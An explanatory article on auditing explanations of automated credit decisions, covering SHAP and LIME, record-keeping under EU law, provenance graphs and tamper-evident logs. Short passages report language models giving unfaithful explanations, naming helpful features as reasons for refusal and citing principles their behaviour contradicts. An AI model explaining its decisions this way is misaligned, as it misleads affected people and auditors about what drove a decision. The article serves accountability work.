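# Auditing AI-generated explanations: records, provenance and consistency across user roles

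## What an audit of an explanation has to establish

An explanation of an automated decision is a statement, in numbers or words, of why a system reached that decision. Lenders send explanations to people they turn down, hospital software displays them beside a risk score, and developers read them when a model goes wrong. An auditor checks afterwards whether the provider (the organisation that runs the system and issues its explanations) really gave the explanation, and whether it is true of the model that made the decision.

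The law requires some explanations. A US lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", according to the credit rules quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, wrote in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) that consumer finance law has no exception for advanced technology. Its examiners found that some lenders were too lax about their refusal notices and directed them to test how they pick the reasons, according to Financial Services Perspectives' *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025). In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to a "clear and meaningful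 explanation" of decisions based on high-risk systems, including credit scoring.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations of models that work on tables of data are usually feature attributions. An attribution gives each input feature, such as income, a number that shows how far it pushed the decision up or down. Most providers who compute attributions use LIME or SHAP.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which treats the model as a black box. LIME generates many random variations of the case being explained, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between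 g and the real model f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The explanation holds only near that case, so a feature that matters a lot for one applicant may matter little for another. Because the variations are random, the coefficients also carry some uncertainty, which is the subject of *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019).

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) was introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and its central idea comes from game theory. SHAP starts from the base value, the model's expected output when nothing is known about the applicant. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each moves the expected output. In most models the size of a move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders to get each feature's attribution. The base value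 and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, so an auditor can test a set of SHAP values by checking this sum. The same test doesn't carry over to LIME because, as Lundberg and Lee show, LIME's standard settings don't guarantee that the sum matches the output.

An invented loan refusal will make the arithmetic concrete. The lender's model produces a score, and the lender refuses anyone whose score falls below zero. One applicant's figures are these:

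| Component | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Base value | +0.40 |
| Debt ratio | −0.90 |
| Account age | −0.35 |
| Income | +0.25 |
| Recent missed payment | −0.20 |
| Total | −0.80 |

The model is additive, meaning that one feature's effect never depends on another feature. Each feature has a reference value at which it contributes nothing (the average, in a linear model with independent features), and resetting the feature to that value removes exactly its contribution. Resetting the debt ratio raises the score to +0.10, an approval. Resetting account age alone raises it only to −0.45, and resetting the missed payment alone only to −0.60. Resetting both of these raises it to −0.25, which is still a refusal. In many real models, such as random forests, features interact, and a reset can move the score by more or less than the attribution.

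A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused her at an income of £30,000 and would have lent at £45,000. In general form, the explanation states that the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and would have been p′ if they had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is the smallest that would produce the new outcome, but the paper accepts that a different one may be more useful, for example because the applicant can actually make it. In the invented case, the debt ratio's contribution only has to shrink from −0.90 to −0.10, so the ratio need not reach its reference value.

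Attributions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, describes a hypothetical loan refusal with four SHAP values, including −0.25 for an income of $25,000. The system then tells the applicant that she would probably have been approved with an income of about $43,000. That figure can't be calculated from the four SHAP values; someone has to run the model again at the higher income.

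The remaining kind is text from a language model. Few applicants can use a column of signed decimals, so developers increasingly have a language model write the letter from it. The text can then differ from those numbers in ways that *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) sorts into errors of rank, sign and value. In the example refusal, calling the missed payment the main reason would be a rank error, telling the applicant that her income counted against her would be a sign error, and misquoting her income would be a value error.

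Sign errors are common in weaker models. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. The models had to explain each decision from the person's profile and the three largest SHAP values. On German credit data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a feature's effect right 98% of the time, while GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, did so 60.5% of the time. In 86% of the sign errors across the study, the text presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods because they sound reasonable but contradict the numbers.

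A language model can also make a decision and then explain it, with no attribution in between. Nothing in that procedure ties the explanation to whatever produced the answer, so its value has to be tested. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how a language model would answer a slightly altered case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. But for about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, every predictor was wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

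### Four roles, four texts

Who receives an explanation matters as much as how it was computed. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) divides the people around a machine learning system into creators, owners, operators, executors (who make decisions informed by the system), decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. Four roles are enough for explaining single decisions: the affected person, the operator (who works with the system and may have to defend its output in person), the developer, and the auditor (including regulators and courts).

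People in different roles need different things from an explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the affected person, which are to understand the decision, to contest it, and to know what to change next time. An operator needs to notice when an input looks wrong and to pass on something meaningful. Developers look for faults and want every number with its sign. An auditor wants claims specific enough to test and some account of where they came from. According to Herrera's survey, regulators need logs and other structured records, and fluent prose does not meet that need. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says that staff, affected people and auditors may each need a different level of detail, and that the language should depend on what they already know.

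For the invented refusal, one sentence for each role might run as follows.

- Affected person: "We refused your application mainly because your debts are high for your income; with a debt ratio at our reference level and everything else the same, we would have approved it."
- Operator: "Debt ratio weighs most against this applicant, with account age and a recent missed payment behind it, while income counts in the applicant's favour; check the debt figure before you confirm the refusal."
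- Developer: "Score −0.80 against a threshold of 0: base +0.40, debt ratio −0.90, account age −0.35, income +0.25, recent missed payment −0.20."
- Auditor: "The score was −0.80; resetting debt ratio alone gives +0.10 and an approval, resetting any other single feature leaves a refusal, and the stored record identifies the model version and inputs behind these figures."

Each of these is a role version, an explanation of the same decision written for one role. No two contain the same information, nor should they. For example, the applicant's version omits account age, and the developer's omits advice. All of them are based on the evidence record, a fixed, machine-readable statement of the decision, its inputs and its attributions.

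### Four questions

Suppose the applicant complains and an auditor arrives a year later. There are four things to find out.

1. Did the provider really give this explanation, and how did it produce it?
2. Has anyone altered the record since?
3. Do the role versions agree?
4. Is the explanation faithful, that is, does it match what actually drove the model's decision?

It is tempting to treat a good answer to one of these as evidence for the next. It mostly isn't.

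Suppose the applicant still has her genuine letter, it matches the lender's copy, and the stored provenance (the history of the data, models, prompts and people behind the letter) is complete. After the complaint, however, an employee opened the evidence record and exchanged the figures for account age and the missed payment, to make the refusal seem more the result of the applicant's own conduct. The total is still −0.80. The letter still fits the record because it mentions only debt, and nothing visible in the record shows that the figures were exchanged.

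A log that nobody has altered can still contain contradictory explanations. The lender's letter may say the applicant's income counted against her, while a staff note says the same income counted in her favour. Errors of this kind do occur. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a draft explanation for a stroke patient that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had counted against it. An automatic reviewer in the system caught the error.

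Agreement among the four versions shows that they share a source, but that source can be wrong. Suppose all four list debt ratio first because the lender wrote them from one record, but the attributions in that record describe a different model. The model that refused the applicant did not use debt and based the refusal on her postcode.

Passing the faithfulness test doesn't answer the earlier questions either, because an accurate attribution on a developer's screen doesn't help an applicant who never received a letter.

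### Honest error and deception

The explanation in the postcode example may have been wrong by accident or by design. The lender may have replaced its scoring model in May and forgotten to point the attribution software at the new one. Or it may have known that it couldn't defend the use of postcodes, and built a respectable-looking model to generate the explanations. The applicant reads the same letter in both cases, but the auditor's checks can establish much more in one than in the other.

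*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) draws a related distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context everyone wants the system to work well, as when a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context interests conflict, as when a bank refuses a loan and its incentives shape what the applicant learns. The paper concludes that explanations computed after individual decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial contexts. But a bank with a strong incentive to mislead may still send letters that are wrong only by mistake, so the choice of checks should depend on the bank's conduct rather than its incentives.

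Honest mistakes come from the random sampling in LIME, the plausible falsehoods of language models and stale software. A less obvious source is the complexity of the model being explained. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) offers a proof that useful explanations of single decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex models, even when the provider acts with the best intentions, and adds that no later choice of presentation can restore the missing information. The invented loan model is far too simple to have this problem, but a large real model might.

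Even simple checks are useful when the provider is honest, because nobody is hiding the errors. Comparing the letter with the staff note immediately reveals the reversed income. But language models don't make errors at random. In the employment data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, yet GPT-4o mini presented it as a reason against the employee in 37 of 39 cases. If one language model writes both the letter and the staff note, both may contain the same mistake, so the auditor also needs to compare each version with the evidence record.

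A deceiver can easily defeat that comparison by putting the falsehood in the evidence record and writing every version of the explanation from it. Protecting the record against alteration then preserves the falsehood, though it still stops the provider from quietly revising its account when contrary evidence turns up. Running the model again is the stronger check. With the debt ratio reset, the score should rise to +0.10 if the record is right and stay at −0.80 if the model actually relies on postcode. The result settles the matter if the lender is honest, but with a dishonest lender the auditor must also be sure that the model being tested is the one that refused the applicant.

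## Deciding what to record

An auditor who arrives a year after the refusal can check only what the lender kept. The auditor needs the model version to rerun the right model, and the letter to compare its wording with the numbers. So the lender has to decide what to keep in its explanation log (the stored evidence records, role versions and their provenance) before anyone complains, and the law specifies little of what the log must contain.

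### What the law requires

The EU AI Act uses "provider" for the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. We assume the invented lender built the scoring model it uses, so it is both a provider and a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates when deployers use it. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and not for other uses such as credit scoring. For remote biometric identification, the log must show the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

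Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Banks keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to hold. A lender outside those banking rules might delete its logs after six months, so they would be unavailable for an audit at twelve months.

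None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

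The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duty to log.

It is unclear how much effect Article 86 will have before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts a private lender from both the logging duty and Article 86 as long as it makes no significant design changes to its existing model. Systems meant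 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For now, the older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably matters more. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU Court of Justice explained what it requires in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, automatically assessed the customer's creditworthiness. The Court held that the company owed the customer an explanation of the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, might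 be enough.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court answered that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer sees. A lender therefore needs to keep more than it tells the applicant. Even if she gets only two sentences about her debt ratio, a judge may want the reference values, the weights and evidence that this procedure was applied to her.

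None of the AI Act's logging duties expressly covers the text of an explanation. Article 12 concerns events in the high-risk system, and a letter that a separate language model writes afterwards is hard to fit under any of its three purposes. Article 86 requires the deployer to give an explanation but not to keep a copy. US law is stricter. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep the refusal notice and the statement of reasons for 25 months in consumer cases. A European lender has good reason to do the same, since it may have to prove to a data protection authority what it told the applicant.

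Technical standards should eventually add detail. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final draft, the last stage before publication. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is a draft that also covers transparency and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which should clarify what the logs are for, is due by 2 September 2027.

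### The fields of the record

The table below lists what the lender should keep for the applicant's letter. The first four fields belong to the evidence record. The rest give the provenance of one role version, so the staff note written from the same evidence record needs its own provenance fields.

| Field | In the loan refusal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Debt ratio, account age, income and missed payment, as the model received them | Which facts about the applicant went into the score? |
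| Decision | Score −0.80, threshold 0, refusal | Which outcome does the letter have to explain? |
| Model version | loan-score 3.1 | Which model should the auditor rerun? |
| Explanation method, settings and random seed | SHAP, January 2026 reference values, no random sampling | Can the auditor recompute the attributions? |
| Prompt | Letter prompt 12, the language model's version and its settings | What did the lender ask the language model to write? |
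| Role profile | Affected person: plain words, main reason, what would change the outcome | Which omissions did the lender intend? |
| Retrieved sources | Refusal-letter policy, version 5 | Where did statements that are not in the evidence record come from? |
| Drafts | One, calling the missed payment the main reason | What changed before the letter went out? |
| Reviewer's verdict | Automatic check rejected the draft; officer 27 approved the final text | Did anyone check the letter, and against what? |
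| Final text | The letter, word for word | What did the applicant read? |
| Recipient's role | Affected person | Did the right version reach the right person? |
| Time | Decision at 10:14 and approval at 10:31 on 3 March 2026 | Which prompts, policies and models were in force? |

The input field should hold the values that reached the model and a pointer to the application form, because those values can differ from what is on the form. If the applicant left the age of her account blank and the lender's software filled in a default, an auditor who has only the form can't tell where the −0.35 came from.

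The explanation settings are easy to leave out because the attributions look complete without them. Suppose the lender later adopts a new reference value for the debt ratio, one closer to this applicant's own figure. The model and its score stay the same, but the debt ratio's contribution shrinks from −0.90 to −0.60 and the base value falls from +0.40 to +0.10. The sum still comes out right:

0.10 − 0.60 − 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.80

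According to the letter, the applicant would have received the loan with a debt ratio "at our reference level". This is true under the January reference values but false under the later ones, because resetting her debt ratio to the new value would raise the score only to −0.20, which is still a refusal. An auditor can't judge the claim without knowing which set applied.

The role profile contains the instructions for writing a version of the explanation, while the recipient's role, which can look like the same field, records the capacity in which someone actually received that version. If a clerk mistakenly attaches the staff note to the applicant's email, every sentence in it may be accurate, but the applicant still hasn't received the explanation the lender owes her.

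Drafts are worth recording because they are the only evidence of how often the writing goes wrong. Final texts show only the errors that got through. The draft of the stroke explanation in the previous section contained sign errors, but the explanation would look faultless in a log of final texts. Drafts are also evidence about the reviewers. If an officer has approved four thousand letters and sent none back, the auditor should find out whether the officer reads them.

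Most of the record should be structured data rather than prose. Both will be useful, though, because the Omnibus gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, access to documentation under the Act "in accessible language and machine-readable format".

### The record as a graph

A table of fields doesn't show what was made from what. For example, it has one field for the model version, but the lender used a model twice, once to score the applicant and once to compute the attributions. If the software loaded different versions for the two jobs, the table can't record both.

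PROV fills this gap. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013 as a general way to describe where things come from. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a form, a model or a letter. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as scoring. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. A handful of relations connect them:

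| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(activity, entity) | The activity took the entity as an input |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | The activity produced the entity |
| wasDerivedFrom(entity 2, entity 1) | Entity 2 came from entity 1 |
| wasAttributedTo(entity, agent) | The agent bears responsibility for the entity |
| wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent) | The agent had a part in the activity |
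| actedOnBehalfOf(agent 2, agent 1) | Agent 1 had authority over agent 2 |

The first five all lead from a result back to its origins or to the people behind it, so an auditor can start at the letter and follow them until there are none left.

Here is the loan refusal in PROV's own notation, slightly simplified:

```
used(scoring, application)
used(scoring, loan-score-3.1)
wasGeneratedBy(decision, scoring)

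used(attribution, application)
used(attribution, decision)
used(attribution, loan-score-3.1)
wasGeneratedBy(evidence-record, attribution)

used(writing, evidence-record)
used(writing, prompt-12)
used(writing, letter-policy-5)
used(writing, letter-writer-2026-01)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, writing)

used(check, draft)
used(check, evidence-record)
wasGeneratedBy(verdict-1, check)

used(revision, draft)
used(revision, verdict-1)
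used(revision, evidence-record)
used(revision, letter-writer-2026-01)
wasGeneratedBy(letter, revision)
wasDerivedFrom(letter, draft)

activity(review, 2026-03-03T10:29:00, 2026-03-03T10:31:00)
used(review, letter)
used(review, evidence-record)
wasGeneratedBy(verdict-2, review)
wasAssociatedWith(review, officer-27)
actedOnBehalfOf(officer-27, lender)

entity(verdict-1, [outcome="rejected"])
entity(verdict-2, [outcome="approved"])
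entity(letter-writer-2026-01, [type="LanguageModel"])
```

The automatic check rejected the draft for ranking the missed payment above the debt ratio. The language model then revised the draft, and officer 27 approved the revision.

The lender can store this graph in a database and query it in SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs, in which a question mark stands for whatever the database has to find. The first query asks which model version produced the text of the letter:

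```
SELECT ?model WHERE {
  :letter prov:wasGeneratedBy ?step .
  ?step   prov:used           ?model .
  ?model  a                   :LanguageModel .
}
```

The database looks up the activity that generated the letter (the revision) and returns the one language model the revision used, letter-writer-2026-01. To find the scoring model, the auditor traces further back, through the evidence record and the decision, to the scoring and its model, loan-score-3.1.

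The second query asks who approved the letter:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?review  prov:used              :letter .
  ?review  prov:wasAssociatedWith ?person .
  ?verdict prov:wasGeneratedBy    ?review .
  ?verdict :outcome               "approved" .
}
```

The result is officer-27. The last line is needed because PROV has no relation for approval. Association shows only that the officer took part in the review, and the officer may have rejected the letter. The query also applies to the letter rather than the draft. If someone edits the letter after the review, the edited text should enter the graph as a new entity, and the same query on that entity will return nobody.

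The graph can also expose the honest mistake described earlier, in which attribution software still runs an old scoring model. A query across the whole log that compares the model version used for scoring with the one used for attribution would list every affected letter. This works only if the attribution software records the version it actually loaded. If it copies the version number from a settings file that nobody has updated, the graph will wrongly show a match.

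The times are useful too. Officer 27 spent two minutes on the letter, long enough to compare two sentences with five numbers. The second query would not have distinguished this from an approval after three seconds.

### What published designs add

The graph covers one letter and leaves out how loan-score 3.1 came to be in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a system's whole lifecycle, from the choice of a base model and its training data to deployment and incidents. Every event has the same core fields, including a time, actor, event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A chain of values computed from earlier entries makes later changes to the log detectable.

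Their most useful addition for explanations is to log human decisions as events in the same sequence. An approval permits something, a waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation formally states something, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each is logged with its owner, reasons and scope. Suppose the lender's log contains a waiver from late February that lets officers approve letters without opening the evidence record during a busy month. The second query would still return officer-27, but the auditor would interpret the approval quite differently. The designers also suggest that high-risk systems could have stricter rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment event.

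Ojewale and colleagues describe a case in which a bank's chatbot gives a customer mortgage advice that the underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators want to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use that day, and who had authorised them. The researchers write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. Their audit trail puts it in one place, but they acknowledge that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so the bank still has to interview staff and analyse the logs to find out why the customer got bad advice.

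Their design suits explanations badly in one respect. To protect privacy, they favour metadata over raw text, and their demonstration software stores a hash of each response with at most a short preview. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text, and changing a single character changes the code. If the applicant still has her letter, the auditor can compute its hash and confirm that it is the letter the lender sent. But the auditor can't recover a lost letter from its hash, or use the hash to check whether the letter agrees with the staff note. A log of explanations therefore needs to keep the full text for at least as long as someone may contest the decision.

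Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, goes inside the text. A language model drafts an explanation as a set of separate claims, each linked to the evidence for it, and a rule-based program decides whether the draft may enter the official record. The program makes five checks:

1. Every claim has at least one piece of evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
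2. All the evidence comes from permitted sources.
3. All the steps that the rules require are present.
4. No two claims conflict without the graph showing the conflict.
5. Every part that a language model wrote has its model version, prompt version, retrieved sources and human edits on record.

If a draft fails, the program reports the fault and the drafting starts again.

In the loan letter, the claim that debts were the main reason would have to point to the −0.90 in the evidence record. An auditor could then trace the phrase to the number, which the PROV graph above doesn't allow because it treats the letter as a single object. The paper offers worked examples and arguments from the design but no trial with real cases.

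The checks also don't test whether the evidence supports a claim, because evidence completeness only requires a link. Suppose the letter told the applicant that her income counted against her and linked this to the income attribution of +0.25. The claim would pass because it has evidence from a permitted source and contradicts nothing else in the letter, even though it gets the direction wrong. Catching this error requires another rule that compares the direction of each claim with the sign of the number. That rule is easy to write for attributions but much harder to write for evidence in prose.

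*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Polat and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that uses provenance to answer questions about a machine learning system. The software adds a result's provenance, such as its data sources, to the prompt, and the language model answers from that and its general knowledge. One conversation was about a description of Oscar-winning actors that the system had learned. The user asked about actors who had won for something other than acting, and the chatbot replied that the metadata didn't cover this.

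To test the chatbot, the researchers had language models play six kinds of user, including a curious citizen and an AI engineer, and had another language model grade the conversations from 1 to 5. Average scores for correctness ranged from 4.2 for the business strategist to 5.0 for the curious citizen and the data skeptic. Scores for transparency were lower, between 3.4 and 4.0. No people took part, and the researchers warn that the personas may not reflect real human behaviour. The results show that a chatbot can adapt one set of records to different audiences and satisfy another language model. It is still unknown whether an applicant would understand her refusal any better. The chatbot also mixes provenance with general knowledge, which is a problem for an auditor, who can trace only the provenance.

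In *Explainability-by-Design* (2022), Huynh, Moreau and colleagues describe a method in which experts first work out which explanations the organisation will owe and to whom. Engineers then make sure the application logs the necessary data, turn the logs into provenance, and write queries that fetch the facts for each explanation. Predefined plans turn those facts into sentences for a particular audience. The researchers applied the method to two applications and found that a sentence could take as little as two hours to develop.

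A good way to find missing fields is to take each sentence in an explanation and list the records needed to support it. The applicant's letter states that a debt ratio at the reference level would have led to approval. To support that sentence, the lender needs the reference value, the threshold and the score of +0.10 obtained by resetting the debt ratio to the reference value. A lender that starts with whatever its software logs could easily store the base value and all four contributions but omit the reference value, and so be unable to defend the most useful sentence in the letter.

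### Where recording fails

With a good record, an auditor can load the model and the inputs, run everything again, and check whether the same explanation comes out. Often it doesn't, though the reason may be harmless.

The simplest case is a missing random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. The same program with the same seed makes the same choices. The invented lender's SHAP values need no seed, because in an additive model each contribution can be calculated exactly. If the lender had used LIME, which relies on random variations, an auditor without the seed would get slightly different coefficients, perhaps with account age and the missed payment in the opposite order, and couldn't tell whether the difference came from chance or from an employee altering the record. The best remedy after the fact is to run LIME a hundred times with different seeds and see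 whether the recorded coefficients fall within the spread. Coefficients far outside the spread are suspicious, though a small alteration could still fall within it.

A lender can record a seed accurately and still have chosen it to get the explanation it wanted. If it disliked the first explanation, it could try other seeds until one put the missed payment first, then record that seed. It is safer to fix the seed by a rule set in advance, for example by deriving it from the application number.

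Hosted language models are a harder problem because they run on another company's servers, outside the lender's control. Ojewale and colleagues point out that suppliers may keep patching or retraining models after deployment. A name such as "latest" can therefore refer to one model in March and another in April. The lender should request a dated version where the supplier offers one and store any version information returned with the text. It can also send the same few test prompts every day and keep the replies, since a sudden change in them suggests that the model has changed. Once the supplier retires a version, the auditor can't run it, even if the records show exactly which model wrote the letter.

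Replay can fail even when the model is still available and hasn't changed. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely word, and so produce the same text every time. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an open model the same prompt a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. When the researchers rewrote the relevant calculations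 so that batch size no longer affected the results, all thousand answers were identical. A lender that runs its own model could do the same, though the model would run somewhat more slowly, but a lender that rents a model depends on its supplier to do it.

A replay may not reproduce a letter's original wording, so the lender must store that wording, and a difference between the replayed and stored letters is weak evidence of tampering. The auditor should check whether the new letter makes the same claims as the old one, with debt first and the same route to approval. The score of −0.80, the base value and the four contributions come from ordinary arithmetic, so the auditor should expect a replay to reproduce them, apart from rounding.

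Storing everything creates privacy risks for both applicants and staff. The log holds the applicant's income, debts and missed payment, possibly several times over in inputs, prompts and drafts, and a rejected draft may contain false statements about her. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. A record of every officer's verdicts and reading times helps an auditor, but a manager could also use it to rank the officers. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers.

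The usual compromise is to split the record. Names, inputs, prompts, drafts and letters go into a store with a fixed deletion date, while model versions, settings, approvals and times stay in a longer-lived log that refers to the applicant only by a code. The lender should also log the deletion rule, so that an auditor can tell whether missing records were deleted on schedule or to hide something. Once the inputs are deleted, the log can still show that officer 27 approved a letter about a decision by loan-score 3.1, but nobody can rerun the model on the applicant's data to test whether the letter was true. The lender should therefore base the deletion date on how long an applicant has to bring a claim, and suspend deletion if the applicant has already complained.

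## Protecting the record against alteration

A lender can keep every field an auditor needs and still change the contents before the audit. In the earlier example, an employee swapped the figures for account age and the missed payment after the applicant complained, and the record still added up to −0.80. Cryptography can expose such a change if someone outside the lender holds a small piece of data from before it happened.

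### Hashes, chains, signatures and timestamps

SHA-256, the most common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. Nobody has found a practical way to create two inputs with the same hash, or to recover an input from its hash except by guessing. If the lender hashes the evidence record on 3 March and the auditor hashes it again a year later, the two hashes will differ if someone has swapped two figures in the record in the meantime. But an employee who can edit the record can probably also edit a hash stored next to it.

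A hash chain links the entries of a log by computing each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ), where H is the hash function, dᵢ is the new entry and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The newest hash, called the head, therefore depends on every entry in the log. If an employee alters the first of eight entries, all eight hashes change. The employee can recompute them almost instantly, so the chain exposes the change only if a copy of the old head is kept out of the employee's reach.

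The lender can make the head harder to replace by digitally signing it with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key can recompute the chain but can't sign the new head. A valid signature proves only that the signer had a certain key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that seals records of AI agents' work and reports separately how firmly a key is tied to a real identity. The auditor should get the lender's public key from somewhere other than the log, since a forger could supply a false log with a matching key.

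The lender has the private key, so it can sign an altered head and put last year's date on it. A trusted timestamp prevents this backdating. The lender sends the hash to a timestamping authority, a second organisation that adds the current time and signs the two together without seeing the record. A lender that changes the record in 2027 can't get an honest authority to date it March 2026. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that anyone can create a certificate for a timestamping authority and sign whatever time they like, so NovaFabric marks a timestamp as "unanchored" unless it leads back to an authority the auditor has chosen to trust.

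### The Merkle tree

To prove with a hash chain that the applicant's letter is in the log, the lender would have to give her everything it logged afterwards, including other people's records. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, avoids this. Crosby and Wallach (2009) proposed a tree of this kind in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, for a log whose keeper nobody trusts. In their setting, auditors challenge the keeper to prove that individual entries are still present and that the log agrees with its earlier states.

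Suppose the lender's log has eight entries, seven of them about our applicant:

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence record | H1 |
| 2 | Staff note (operator's version) | H2 |
| 3 | Rejected draft of the letter | H3 |
| 4 | Final letter (affected person's version) | H4 |
| 5 | Officer 27's approval | H5 |
| 6 | Developer's version | H6 |
| 7 | Auditor's version | H7 |
| 8 | Next applicant's evidence record | H8 |

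The lender hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left:

```
                      root
               /                \
          H1234                  H5678
         /     \                /     \
      H12       H34          H56       H78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a widely used version of the hash tree. An entry d is hashed as H(0x00 ‖ d), and a pair of hashes as H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right). The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

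If the employee swaps the two figures in entry 1, four hashes change: H1, H12, H1234 and the root. The other eleven stay the same. Anyone who kept the old root can tell that something has changed, and an auditor who also has the old hashes can follow the changes down to entry 1.

To prove that the letter is in the log, the lender gives the applicant three hashes, H3, H12 and H5678. She, or more likely software acting for her, then does the following:

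1. Hash the letter to get H4.
2. Combine H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Combine H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the letter differs from entry 4 by one character, the last comparison fails. These three hashes are an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log for AI agents on personal computers and reports proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the predicted 14 hashes.

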